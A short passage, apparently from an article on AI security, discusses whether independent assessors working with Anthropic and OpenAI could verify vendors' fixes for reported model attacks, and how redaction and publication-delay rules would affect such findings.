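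With the right access, such an assessor could settle many of the questions finders and vendors dispute. It could run the reported attack on the builds from before and after the fix, try variants the developers hadn't seen, and check the logs to see which model answered. But neither company has presented the arrangement as a way to verify security fixes. OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed in advance, so OpenAI would have to agree to include such checks. Finders have no announced right to refer a dispute to them.

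The publication rules would probably matter less. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Either company might reasonably remove the wording of an attack that still works. The assessor could still publish that the original attack failed in 300 trials and a variant succeeded in 12, which is what customers need to know. A long delay would do more harm, since the vendor might have replaced the model before the result came out.
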